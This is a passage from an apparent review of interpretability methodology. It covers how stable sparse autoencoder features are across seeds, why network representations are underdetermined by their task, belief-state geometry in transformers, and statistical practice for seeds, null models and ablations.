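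This subspace is much larger than a plane, though. By their measure, unstable features fill about 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for the same number of stable features. A random 450-dimensional subspace would contain, on average, 59% of a direction's squared length, so some of the overlap between runs is expected by chance.

An artificial dataset with 100 known features in 32 dimensions showed more directly how the instability could arise. Twenty of the features lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but features from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Twenty directions in a plane overlap so heavily that many other sets of directions fit the data about as well. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that every unstable feature in a real model has this cause.

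### Matched features with different effects

Even when directions recur, the features may not do the same thing, because they can be active on different inputs. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on two image-processing networks, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed a feature, separately removed its match from another seed's autoencoder, and compared the resulting changes in the network's output. A pair passed if

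‖δ′ − δ‖² / ‖δ‖² ≤ 0.25

where δ and δ′ are the two changes.

In the three settings tested, 12%, 41% and 70% of matched pairs passed. No pair passed when Li matched features to an autoencoder with random directions, or shuffled the matches among trained features. The matches are therefore meaningful, but pairs with similar directions could still fail. In the setting with the lowest pass rate, 208 of the 512 pairs whose encoder and decoder similarities were both above 0.7 failed.

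A formula for the difference at the layer itself shows why. The relative error is 1 + r² − 2rcρ, where c is the decoder similarity of the two features, ρ is the cosine similarity of their activity patterns, and r is the overall activity of the second feature divided by that of the first. With r = 1, c = 0.95 and ρ = 0.8, the error is 0.48, almost twice the limit, even though the directions are nearly identical. This error predicted the result of the output test for about 99% of pairs.

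Li's autoencoders trained on only 4,000 images, so longer training might improve the pass rates. For now, a researcher can't assume that removing a feature from a model will have the same effect as removing its match from another run.

### Attempts to raise stability

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a penalty on large weights:

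Loss = reconstruction error + λ_w·(‖W_enc‖² + ‖W_dec‖²)

The decoder directions had a fixed length, so in practice the penalty acted only on the encoder. Under Paulo and Belrose's strict rule, the fraction of features shared across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35% in TopK autoencoders on the small model Pythia 70M. These percentages cover only "alive" features, those whose encoder and decoder weights still point in roughly similar directions.

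The penalty also eliminated about 90% of the features. In the pair of autoencoders they examined most closely, 1,699 of 16,384 remained alive. The proportion of shared features therefore rose from 2% to 35%, but their number rose only from about 330 (2% of 16,384) to about 600 (35% of 1,699). Smaller dictionaries also tend to agree more even without a penalty. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an ordinary autoencoder with about 1,500 features would learn much the same ones, but they did not train one.

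They also tested steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the model's activations to push its text towards a concept. The success rate rose from 6.3% for unregularised features to 13.0% for regularised ones. However, they left out 115 of the 300 regularised features because these had no valid explanation, while all 300 unregularised features had one. If every omitted feature had failed, the regularised rate would be 8.0%, so much of the improvement could come from leaving those features out.

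Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, changed how the autoencoder calculates feature strengths. A standard encoder estimates them in one step, and training then fits the dictionary to those imperfect estimates. Choi and colleagues instead calculated the strengths by solving a small optimisation problem for each input. They also discouraged features that are active together from having similar directions. Across four vision and language settings, feature directions were 17.6% more consistent between seeds than the average for six existing methods, and feature strengths were 35.9% more consistent. The gain over the best of the six would be smaller.

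Their experiments on artificial data give a reason to want consistency between seeds. Across methods and settings, it correlated strongly with recovery of the true features, at 0.90 for directions and 0.99 for strengths.

Another option is to combine runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several autoencoders, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from those that recurred most often. After brief further training, the dictionary had far fewer unstable features than a standard autoencoder and explained nearly as much variance. The extra training made some of its features less reproducible, which suggests that unstable directions help somewhat with reconstruction.

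### Random networks with interpretable features

Interpretability scores may not show which features belong to the model. A common way to score a feature is to have one language model describe it from examples, then test whether a language model can use the description to recognise where the feature is active. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this test to autoencoders trained on networks with random weights.

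Heap and colleagues used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Some of the random networks were the models before training, and others had new random weights on the same scale as the trained ones. In the smaller models, features from random networks scored lower than those from trained networks, but in the largest model the scores were similar. The scores fell to near chance only when they replaced each token's vector with fresh noise every time the token appeared.

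One explanation suggested by that last result is that a random network still responds consistently to its input, so the same word tends to produce similar activations wherever it appears. An autoencoder can then find a feature for that word, and a description such as "fires on this word" will predict the feature's activity well. Most features in random networks fired on only one or a few tokens at every depth, whereas features in later layers of trained models responded to a wider range. Heap and colleagues conclude that high average scores do not show that a model has learned interesting features, but they do not claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models.

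Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the comparison with trained and random versions of GPT-2 and also measured the features' stability across seeds. The random version's features could still have high interpretability scores, but few of them recurred between seeds, so stability distinguished the two versions in a way the scores did not. Heap and colleagues acknowledge that earlier studies had also found differences. Scores separated trained from random networks in a one-layer language model, and autoencoders recovered more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing models than from random ones.

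Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model but randomised part of the autoencoder. They froze the encoder or decoder at its random starting values, or kept each decoder direction close to its starting point. On Gemma 2 2B, these restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. Their scores were also similar for detecting known concepts (0.69 restricted, 0.72 fully trained) and for editing the model's behaviour (0.73 restricted, 0.72 fully trained).

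Korznikov and colleagues suspect that ordinary training also makes only small adjustments to the initial directions, which would help explain why the seed has such a lasting influence.

### A useful decomposition or the model's own features

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space", rather than a complete list of the features the model uses. They stress that larger autoencoders agreed less across seeds, whereas a better tool might be expected to converge on the true set. Later results on size are mixed. When Gerasimov and colleagues quadrupled the dictionary size, the stable fraction fell from 68% to 51% in one layer of Gemma 2 but rose from 34% to 39% in one layer of GPT-2.

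Song and colleagues argue that low agreement between seeds comes largely from the choice of method and that researchers should require consistency as standard. They cite a theorem about dictionaries that reconstruct suitable data exactly with k active features. If no two sets of feature strengths produce the same activations, any two such dictionaries must be identical apart from the order and scale of their features. Real autoencoders do not reconstruct their data exactly, so the theorem does not guarantee that they will agree.

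Features can also vary between runs when the dictionary is larger than the number of true features. Song and colleagues trained autoencoders with 160 features on artificial data with 80 true features. The learned features matched the true ones well, at 0.95, but matched those from other runs at only 0.77, because the spare capacity allowed several good approximations. Nobody knows the right dictionary size for a language model, or whether one exists.

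Better training can make the tool more repeatable, but repeatability does not show that the features come from the model rather than from the researcher's choices. Principal component analysis normally gives the same directions every time, whether or not the model uses them separately. Similarly, when several dictionaries are equally good, a penalty that favours one of them makes the result stable, but the researcher chose that penalty. A nonnegativity constraint has a similar effect in grid networks, where it selects hexagons from the many patterns that fit the network's target.

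In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recommend reporting how stable features are across seeds and describing a dictionary as one valid approximate decomposition. They also recommend testing claims about what a feature does by intervening on the model. Removing the feature should remove the concept from the model's responses, activating it alone should produce the concept, and neither intervention should change anything else.

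## What a task fixes in a network and what it leaves open

Training rewards a network for its outputs, and many different hidden layers can produce the same outputs. Knowing the task is therefore not enough to predict what the hidden units will encode.

Inferring the task from the representations is also unsafe, because one hidden layer can serve several tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues note that when a trained network's representations match the brain's, neuroscientists often conclude that the brain is solving the problem the network was trained on. But grid-like maps have appeared in networks trained to path-integrate, to encode position and to predict observations, so we can't tell from the maps alone which of these the brain is doing.

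### A network with two hidden units

A very small network shows both ambiguities. It has two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, with no nonlinearity. The hidden activity is h = W₁x and the output is y = W₂h. The task is to multiply the first input by 4 and copy the second. One solution, with a semicolon separating the rows of each matrix, is

W₁ = [2, 0; 0, 1] and W₂ = [2, 0; 0, 1], so W₂W₁ = [4, 0; 0, 1]

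Each hidden unit responds to one input. Now rotate the hidden activity by 45 degrees with a matrix R, and undo the rotation in the next layer with its transpose Rᵀ:

RW₁ = [1.41, −0.71; 1.41, 0.71] and W₂Rᵀ = [1.41, 1.41; −0.71, 0.71]

The product of these two matrices is still [4, 0; 0, 1], because RᵀR is the identity matrix. The outputs are the same for every input, but both hidden units now respond to both inputs. Any other angle would also leave the outputs unchanged, so no amount of training data for this task could determine what a single unit encodes.

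Rotation preserves the lengths of the hidden activity patterns and the angles between them, but the task doesn't fix those either. Any invertible matrix Q can replace R if the next layer applies Q⁻¹. For example, Q = [1, 1; 0, 1] shears the hidden space. The first layer's weights become [2, 1; 0, 1] and the second layer's become [2, −2; 0, 1]. Multiplying the second layer's matrix by the first's still gives [4, 0; 0, 1].

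| Version | Hidden activity for input (1, 0) | Hidden activity for input (0, 1) | Angle between them | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 0) | (0, 1) | 90° | 10 |
| Rotated | (1.41, 1.41) | (−0.71, 0.71) | 90° | 10 |
| Sheared | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | 45° | 15 |

A researcher who looked only at the sheared network's hidden layer might conclude that the network treats the two inputs as similar, although it maps them to unrelated outputs.

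The same hidden layer can also be used for different tasks. If we keep the original W₁ and change W₂ to [0, 1; 2, 0], the first output now equals the second input, and the second output equals 4 times the first input.

### How a constraint gives units a preferred tuning

A penalty on squared weights would rule out the sheared version, where they sum to 15 instead of 10. Neither that penalty nor one on squared activity would distinguish the original from the rotated version, because rotation preserves both sums.

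Requiring hidden activity to be nonnegative does distinguish them when the inputs are also nonnegative. The rotated network breaks this rule because the input (0, 1) gives its first unit an activity of −0.71. In every rotated version, the two activity patterns in the table stay perpendicular, and if two perpendicular patterns have no negative entries, no unit can be active in both. Each unit must therefore respond to only one input, and the constraint leaves open only which unit responds to which input.

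If the inputs can be negative, each unit needs an added constant to keep its activity at or above zero. When both inputs vary independently between −1 and 1, the original units need constants of 2 and 1, whose squares add up to 5. After the 45-degree rotation, each unit needs a constant of 2.12, and the squares add up to 9. The rest of the average squared activity is the same in both versions, so a penalty on squared activity now favours one input per unit. Hexagonal maps have the same kind of advantage in the grid models because they need the smallest upward shift.

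The preferred tuning also depends on the data. If only one of the two inputs is ever active at a time, the rotated units need constants of 1.41 each. The squares then add up to 4, less than the original's 5, so mixing the inputs becomes the preferred option. Tuning depends on the objective as well, since some of the models with nonnegative firing that Dorrell and Whittington review produce place cells and others produce hexagonal grids.

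### Function and representation in linear networks

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) derive formulas for all the optimal solutions of two-layer linear networks. The formulas hold for any training data, as long as the hidden layer is wide enough. They describe a hidden layer by its representational similarity matrix, which lists the dot product between the layer's activity patterns for every pair of inputs.

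If the network only has to solve the task, this matrix can take almost any form. For a network that learned where items belonged in a hierarchy, Braun and colleagues chose an optimal solution in which the hidden activity for the items, plotted as points, formed the outline of an elephant.

Penalties remove most of this freedom. Minimising the squared hidden activity and output weights leaves only one possible similarity matrix, which in the example reflected the hierarchy. Minimising all the squared weights also leaves only one, but in the example it mixed the hierarchy with similarities between the inputs. The modeller's choice of penalty therefore affects even representations that follow the task. Under either penalty, the hidden layer can still rotate freely, so the tuning of single units remains undetermined.

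This freedom complicates common ways of comparing networks. Braun and colleagues took random walks through the optimal solutions and used linear regression to predict one network's hidden activity from another's. The scores depended mainly on which penalties the solutions satisfied, and much less on whether the two networks computed the same function. Networks without the penalties also represented parts of the input that the task didn't need, which gave the regression more patterns to use for prediction. Schaeffer and colleagues had suspected something similar of the networks that best predicted mouse neurons.

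If the task permits elephants, why do trained networks so often have representations that resemble the task? Braun and colleagues considered three possible pressures. Performing well on new data doesn't require such representations, and neither does resisting noise in the inputs. Resisting noise in the weights does. With suitably scaled noise, the expected error over P training examples is

(‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² + c) / 2P

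where X contains the inputs and c doesn't depend on the solution. In the two-unit network, the first two terms add up to 10 for the original and rotated versions and 15 for the sheared one. Weight noise therefore penalises the distorted geometry but not the rotation.

Networks with nonlinear units have similar freedom. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 ReLU units to recognise handwritten digits. They then reshaped its hidden activity for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing the predicted digit for any training image. Other changes, such as adding hidden units with no outgoing weights, preserved the outputs exactly. Those units can be as active as any others, so they would show up in rate maps and principal components even though they don't affect the output. The amount of activity that represents a feature is therefore a poor guide to how much the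 network relies on that feature.

These results show which solutions exist, but not which ones training usually finds. Braun and colleagues note that gradient descent may itself favour solutions with small weights.

### How much trained networks vary

In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) measured the variation directly. They trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks, covering four architectures, two activation functions, three sizes, four strengths of weight penalty and 30 seeds. In the flip-flop task, three inputs occasionally pulse to +1 or −1, and the network must keep outputting the value of the latest pulse on each, so it has to store one of eight possible combinations.

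The first analysis compared the geometry of the networks' activity by measuring how well a linear transformation could align one network's activity with another's. Networks clustered by architecture and activation function. When the task was to add up a noisy signal, trained ReLU networks were more similar to untrained ReLU networks than to trained tanh networks. A high similarity score can therefore reflect a shared activation function rather than a shared solution.

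The second comparison used fixed points, which are states where the network's activity stays constant, or almost constant, as long as the input is constant. In the flip-flop task, a typical network had eight stable fixed points, one for each combination, and unstable ones between them that directed activity from one memory to another. Maheswaranathan and colleagues started each network 100 times near each fixed point and recorded where it ended up. The maps of these transitions were very similar across architectures and activation functions.

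This is good evidence for a shared solution, with two qualifications. The comparison left out networks with an unusual number of fixed points (under 10% of the total), which are the most likely to have solved the task differently. In the adding-up task, the arrangement of fixed points still varied with the activation function. Simple recurrent networks kept the running total along one dimension, while gated networks such as LSTMs spread it over many.

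Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, asked what makes networks vary more or less. They trained 3,400 networks on four tasks, one of them path integration, and stopped training at the same error for every network on a task. They then compared networks that differed only in their random initial weights, typically 50 at a time, in three ways:

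- For dynamics, they fitted a linear rule to the way each network's activity changed over time and compared the rules, allowing for rotation.
- For weights, they compared the recurrent connections after finding the best way to reorder the units.
- For behaviour, they measured how much the networks' errors differed on trials or delays twice as long as those in training.

| Change to the training set-up | Variation in dynamics | Variation in weights | Variation in behaviour |
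|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | Lower | Higher | Lower |
| Stronger feature learning | Lower | Higher | Higher |
| Larger network | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| Penalty favouring sparse or low-rank weights | Lower | Lower | Lower |

Feature learning here means how much training changes a network's internal features from their random starting values. Huang and colleagues held it constant while varying network size, because larger networks otherwise tend to learn fewer new features, which can make their dynamics vary more.

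The result for harder tasks is relevant to the grid-cell dispute. In the harder version of path integration, networks had to track position in three dimensions instead of two, and their dynamics became more alike. That fits the suggestion that the sweep of 11,000 networks found so many solutions without grids partly because its task was easy. But Huang and colleagues didn't examine the tuning of single units, and they report that the four factors didn't constrain the geometry of the activity in the same way as the dynamics. A harder task might therefore lead networks to update their position more similarly without giving them grid-like units.

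### A geometry derived before it was measured

The 2018 modellers knew what grid cells looked like before they trained their networks. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues instead calculated from the training data what pattern a network's activity should contain, then looked for it.

They trained small transformers to predict the next symbol in sequences produced by hidden Markov models. Such a model moves at random between hidden states and emits a symbol with each move. A predictor sees only the symbols, so the best it can do is keep a belief, a list η of the probabilities that the model is in each state. After symbol x, the belief becomes

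η′ = η·T(x) / (η·T(x)·1)

where entry (i, j) of the matrix T(x) is the probability that state i emits x and moves to state j. The final 1 stands for a column of ones, so the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

One of their examples repeats the pattern 0, 1, random bit. Before a predictor has seen any symbols, all three positions in the pattern are equally likely, and so are 0 and 1. After a 1 and then a 0, the next symbol must be either the fixed 0 or the fixed 1, again with equal chances. Both beliefs about the position give the same prediction for the next symbol. But if that symbol is 0, a 1 must follow in the second case, while in the first a 1 has a probability of only two thirds. A network that merged the two beliefs would therefore make worse predictions one step later.

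Shai and colleagues predicted that a trained transformer would represent such beliefs distinctly, and that a linear map from its activity would recover their geometry. For a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states, the possible beliefs form a fractal inside a triangle. The same fractal appeared in a two-dimensional projection of the transformer's 64-dimensional activity. A map fitted to 20% of the inputs also worked on the rest, and the pattern disappeared when the researchers shuffled which belief went with which input.

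A second process had 36 beliefs, many of which gave the same prediction for the next symbol. All the layers together contained the whole geometry, but no single layer did. Distances between the network's representations followed distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95) much more closely than they followed distances between next-symbol predictions (R² = 0.31).

The task accounts for only part of this success. A theorem that Shai and colleagues cite implies that a recurrent network can predict optimally only if its state contains everything about the past that matters for the future. It doesn't imply that a linear map can recover this information, and someone has hand-built a transformer that solves the second process perfectly without a linear belief geometry. The linear format seems to come from training.

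That format recurs across architectures. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (Riechers, Elliott and Shai, 2025) found the predicted geometry in trained transformers, LSTMs, GRUs and simple recurrent networks, but not in untrained ones. For transformers and LSTMs, the similarities between pairs of beliefs matched the theory with an R² of 0.99 to 1.00 in all three processes tested. Two of these processes need infinitely many states in an ordinary hidden Markov model but have a compact description in a more general kind of model. The networks' activity matched the compact description much better than it matched an ordinary model that remembers only the last three symbols.

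Architecture still affects how networks compute their beliefs and how accurate those beliefs are. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) argues that attention modifies the ideal updating process. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025), a Mamba network, which carries information forward in a running state, tracked hidden states with an average error of 0.027 bits, compared with 0.049 for a transformer.

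Networks can also represent the same belief in fewer dimensions. If a process consists of ten independent parts with two states each, a full belief covers 1,024 combinations and needs 1,023 dimensions. Ten separate beliefs, one for each part, contain the same information in ten dimensions. According to *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), tests on processes made of independent parts support the hypothesis that networks use separate beliefs. To predict the geometry, a researcher therefore has to know the task and also make an assumption about whether the network uses the representation with fewer dimensions.

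In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for belief geometry in six open-weight language models with up to about 9 billion parameters. They gave the language models sequences of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them newly designed. Linear maps recovered the beliefs with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and process. However, they had chosen processes that the language models could predict well. Some of the fit was also not specific to the process, since activity produced by sequences with only short-range structure gave surprisingly high scores in three of the four families of processes.

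Balcells and colleagues then replaced the belief in the model's activity at the last ten positions with a different one. The model's output moved towards the prediction that the new belief implied, but inserting a random belief did not have this effect. Because a belief determines the probabilities of the next symbol, the intervention may have worked only by changing those probabilities. It is still unresolved whether the models use the rest of the belief for later predictions.

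### Whether population structure is more robust than tuning

These findings suggest that single-unit tuning is largely arbitrary, while more abstract properties of the whole population recur across networks. The best evidence is the shared arrangement of fixed points in the flip-flop task and the belief geometry found in four architectures. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports a more mixed case, in which the group of units producing one rhythm stayed relatively independent of the others in most training runs, but other parts of the solution varied.

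Some of this robustness comes from the measurements. A linear map can recover the inputs equally well from the original, rotated and sheared versions of the two-unit network, because it can undo the rotation or shear. Using a linear map is appropriate for testing what information a network has, but it makes agreement easier to find than a comparison of rate maps would.

Abstract structure can also vary. As the dispute over Clocks and Pizzas showed, the first layer's activity forms a disc in some modular-addition networks and a torus in others. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports that even recurrent networks with identical hyperparameters reached qualitatively different solutions, although these solutions fell into a handful of types.

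The strongest counterexamples come from researchers who searched for unusual solutions. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) returns to the flip-flop task. It starts from trained networks, whose stable states form the corners of a cube, and changes their weights in directions that hardly affect the error. Without further guidance, the networks' dynamics came to differ from the starting point about as much as those of independently trained networks do. When the search targeted different solutions, the dynamics diverged further even though the weights changed less.

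*Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) trains networks one after another and penalises each for activity that a linear map could predict from the activity of earlier networks. On every task tested, the later networks stored information in changing patterns of activity instead of at fixed points. Some of these networks did better than the usual solutions under difficult conditions outside the training data.

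Ordinary training therefore tends to produce the fixed points that recurred across thousands of networks, but the tasks can be solved without them. Knowing this tendency may be enough to interpret other networks trained in the same way. It is weaker evidence about brains, which evolved and learn differently. A single accurate network without fixed points is enough to refute the claim that its task requires them, while training more networks from new random seeds would only sample the same tendency again.

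## How to test whether a finding is robust

In their general protocol for interpretability studies, Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers define the model and behaviour they want to explain, choose baselines, repeat the analysis with different seeds and settings, and report unfavourable results along with favourable ones. A claim that a task produces a certain representation needs further checks, because the network's training set-up can also produce that representation.

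### Stating the claim

Researchers should first say whether their claim is about the tuning of single units, the geometry of the population's activity or the algorithm the network uses. This stops them from treating hexagonal rate maps, for example, as evidence of a particular way of updating position.

*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) is a good example of reporting which parts of a finding were reproduced. It tests, on small open models, an earlier finding that a language model writing poetry plans a word in advance. Its interventions reproduced the shape of the original curve, but its probes did not find the planned-word features that the original study described, so the paper reports that it reproduced the curve but not the mechanism.

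A finding can also be more stable at one level than at another. *CircuitSteer* (2026) searches a language model for connections involved in a behaviour, then averages the directions of the features they join to get a steering direction. When the search used different example prompts, the sets of connections overlapped by only 0.58 to 0.77 on the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections in both sets divided by the number in either. The steering directions had a cosine similarity of 0.90 to 0.97, so a claim about the direction would be much safer than a claim about the individual connections.

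Researchers should list the choices they made after seeing results. If they tried ten set-ups and reported the one with grid-like units, they have shown that such units can appear, not that they usually do. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) guarded against selective reporting by publishing the analysis plan before the main runs, drafting an abstract for each possible outcome and keeping a dated log of deviations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on statistical practice, exempts exploratory work from its recommendations because such work aims to generate hypotheses. The exemption is reasonable if new runs then test those hypotheses.

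### Varying the set-up

A robustness test should vary the choices on the list. It should compare only networks that perform the task equally well, since a network that failed to learn the task might lack the pattern for that reason alone.

| What varies | What it means if the pattern disappears but performance does not |
|---|---|
| Seed | The same set-up has several possible outcomes |
| Architecture | The pattern depends on how the network processes its input |
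| Target encoding | The pattern depends on the form of the answer, as it did in the grid-cell sweep |
| Regularisation | The task allows the pattern, but a constraint selects it |
| Measuring tool | The pattern may come from the analysis |

Varying one choice at a time can miss effects that depend on a combination of choices. Hexagonal grids appeared in Sorscher and colleagues' networks only when the target was centre-surround and activity was nonnegative. A researcher who started with a Gaussian target and tanh units, and changed only one of them, would have missed the grids.

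Repeating a run with different seeds tests only the sources of variation that the seed controls. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) tests whether one language model can pass a trait to another through training data. Its five seeds changed the initial weights of the trained component and the order of the data, but all five runs used the same generated dataset, so the spread between them does not include variation between datasets. Results can also change with the hardware, even when the seed is fixed. When *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) repeated an analysis with the same code on a different graphics processor, some scores changed by up to 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1.

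### How many seeds are enough

Suppose each run has the same unknown probability p of developing the pattern. The probability that n independent runs all develop it is pⁿ. If three runs out of three succeed, the one-sided 95% lower limit for p is the value that solves

p³ = 0.05, which gives p = 0.37

Three successes are therefore compatible with a set-up that fails for most seeds. We learn even less from one success in three runs, because the exact two-sided 95% interval for the success rate is about 1% to 91%.

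*The Explainability Illusion* (2026) sorts image-processing transformers into three categories (aligned, inverted and unexplainable) according to how their responses to parts of an image relate to their output. In one training configuration, three networks trained from different seeds each fell into a different category.

To show that failures are rare, a researcher needs many runs. If the failure rate is f, the probability of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to at most 0.05 gives

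n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − f)

| Failure rate to rule out | Runs needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 50% or more | 5 |
| 20% or more | 14 |
| 10% or more | 29 |
| 5% or more | 59 |
| 1% or more | 299 |

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* explains how clinical researchers use the same reasoning when no patient in a small trial has a side effect. The researcher has to fix the number of runs in advance. Bounding the failure rate below 5% takes 59 runs if none fail, but 93 if the study allows for one failure.

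These limits also assume that nobody chose the runs for their results. In the grid-cell sweep, one DoG run in 1,086 succeeded, and the two others with the same settings failed. Those settings drew attention because of the success, so one in three is not a fair estimate of their success rate. Only the two failures are a fair test of the settings, and they are compatible with a success rate as high as 78%.

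Comparing two settings takes more seeds than many studies use. Suppose a researcher runs three seeds at each setting, and the pattern appears in all three runs at one setting and none at the other. If the setting made no difference, the three successes could fall among the six runs in 20 equally likely ways. Two of these give a perfect split, one in each direction, so the two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. Three seeds per setting therefore can't reach the usual 0.05 threshold, even with a perfect split. With four seeds per setting, a perfect split gives 2/70, or about 0.03. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) explains how to choose the number of seeds when the outcome is a performance score instead of a success or failure.

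Many studies have not used seeds this way. *We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) examined 85 articles on language processing and found that more than half used seeds in risky ways, such as relying on a single fixed seed.

### Counting architectures and settings

More seeds reduce the uncertainty about one set-up but provide little information about others. Suppose researchers train four architectures with 100 seeds each, and the pattern appears in every run of three architectures and no run of the fourth. If they treat the 400 runs as independent, they will estimate a success rate of 75%, give or take about 4 percentage points. But the architecture determined every outcome, so they have only four observations about architectures. Three successes out of four give an interval from 19% to 99%.

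In less extreme cases, a standard formula gives the effective number of independent runs:

N_eff = N / [1 + (m − 1)·ρ]

N is the total number of runs, m is the number per architecture, and ρ is the correlation between outcomes of runs that share an architecture. With 400 runs, 100 per architecture and a correlation of 0.1, the effective number of runs is about 37. Training many architectures with a few seeds each therefore supports a claim about architectures in general better than training a few architectures with many seeds. Even the corrected figure is too high, because researchers tend to choose familiar architectures that resemble each other, such as the LSTM and the GRU, rather than drawing them at random.

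The choice of which settings to sample affects comparisons within a sweep as well as its overall percentage. Suppose that, whatever the architecture, grid-like units appear in half of the networks with a DoS target and in no others. If 80% of the simple recurrent networks in the sweep have that target but only 20% of the LSTMs do, grid-like units will seem four times as common in simple recurrent networks. Comparing architectures separately for each target removes this false difference.

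Changing the range of values tried for a single setting can also reverse a conclusion. In *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (2022), whether one optimiser beat another depended on the learning rates considered. *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It* (2021) calls the general problem "hyperparameter deception". Researchers still have to choose the range, as the 2022 paper acknowledges, but if they report it, others can see what the study assumed and extend the range.

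### Null models and ablation

A null model shows what the analysis would find if the network had learned nothing relevant. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis did not correct for the number of brain regions tested, so some regions seemed to respond. The paper demonstrates a similar effect in a language model with random weights, where some components of the activity correlated with whether a film review was positive.

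Different null models rule out different explanations. The null model was filtered noise for grid scores and fully random networks for sparse autoencoders. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests giving random weights to only one block of the network, shuffling the labels, rotating the activity at random, or using a partly trained network. Rotation is useful for testing claims about single units, because it changes only their tuning.

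Null models take little compute to test. If the real network scores higher than all B null versions, the p-value is 1/(B + 1), so 20 null versions are enough for p < 0.05. But this result applies to only one trained network, so the null versions are not a substitute for repeating the training.

A single random control can mislead. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) removed randomly chosen attention heads from Pythia 1B, taking as many from each layer as in its main experiment. The model's score on a pattern-copying test rose from 4% to 36%, which suggested that removing arbitrary heads had a large effect. Across eight more random selections, the score averaged 8% and ranged from under 1% to 28%.

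Ablation, or removing part of the network, tests whether the network uses the pattern. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing the effect with that of removing a random set of the same size. They also distinguish necessity from sufficiency:

Necessity = 1 − (performance without the part) / (normal performance)

Sufficiency = (performance with only the part) / (normal performance)

Suppose a network scores 0.90 normally, 0.85 with a group of units removed and 0.80 with only that group active. The group's necessity is 0.06 and its sufficiency is 0.89. The group can do most of the task alone, but other units can do most of it too when the group is removed. A researcher who only removed the group would wrongly conclude that it plays no role.

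The method of removal also affects the result, as it did when researchers disrupted grid-like units in different ways. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared a naive method of removing attention heads with the correct one, and the two methods' effects had a correlation of 0.001 across the 72 heads of DistilGPT2. The paper also warns about floor effects. DistilGPT2 answered no arithmetic questions correctly even when intact, so unchanged accuracy after an ablation could not show that the removed heads were irrelevant to arithmetic.

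### Reporting failures and predicting a new case

Researchers should publish every run, because readers can't calculate a success rate from successes alone. Failed runs can also change how readers interpret the others. Mahale planned equal numbers of analyses with each of four evaluation metrics, but 52% of the analyses that ran produced no circuit. That share ranged from 0.3% for one metric to 78% for another. As a result, one metric supplied about half of the surviving results instead of a quarter. Mahale also reported that one of the software's seven search methods crashed every time.

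The last step is to predict the result for an untested architecture, which checks whether the explanation holds beyond the cases it was based on. For modular addition, the phase theorem predicts a disc in the first layer of any new network that adds its two embeddings before that layer. A prediction is most informative when a rival explanation predicts a different result.

Researchers also need to decide in advance what would count as failure. Mahale has published the plan for a second study, on a model from a different family, with criteria for confirming or refuting the original result.

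### Several explanations of one network

A finding can pass all these checks even when more than one explanation fits the network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the explanations that fit a single network in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They chose a network small enough to search exhaustively, with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output. It computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two binary inputs is 1.

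There are several ways to compute XOR, including "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a". These give the same answers but use different intermediate values, so they are different algorithms.

In one search, Méloux and colleagues tested every circuit in a network, where a circuit is a subset of units and connections that links inputs to output. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then looked for ways to interpret each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, consistent with its activity, and found about 536 interpretations per circuit on average, or more than 45,000 in total.

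In another search, they started with two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of units that could represent each algorithm's intermediate values. To test a match, they set those units to their activity on a different input and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 matches that passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

Increasing the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of matches with candidate algorithms from 8 to 3,700. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, up to about four gates.

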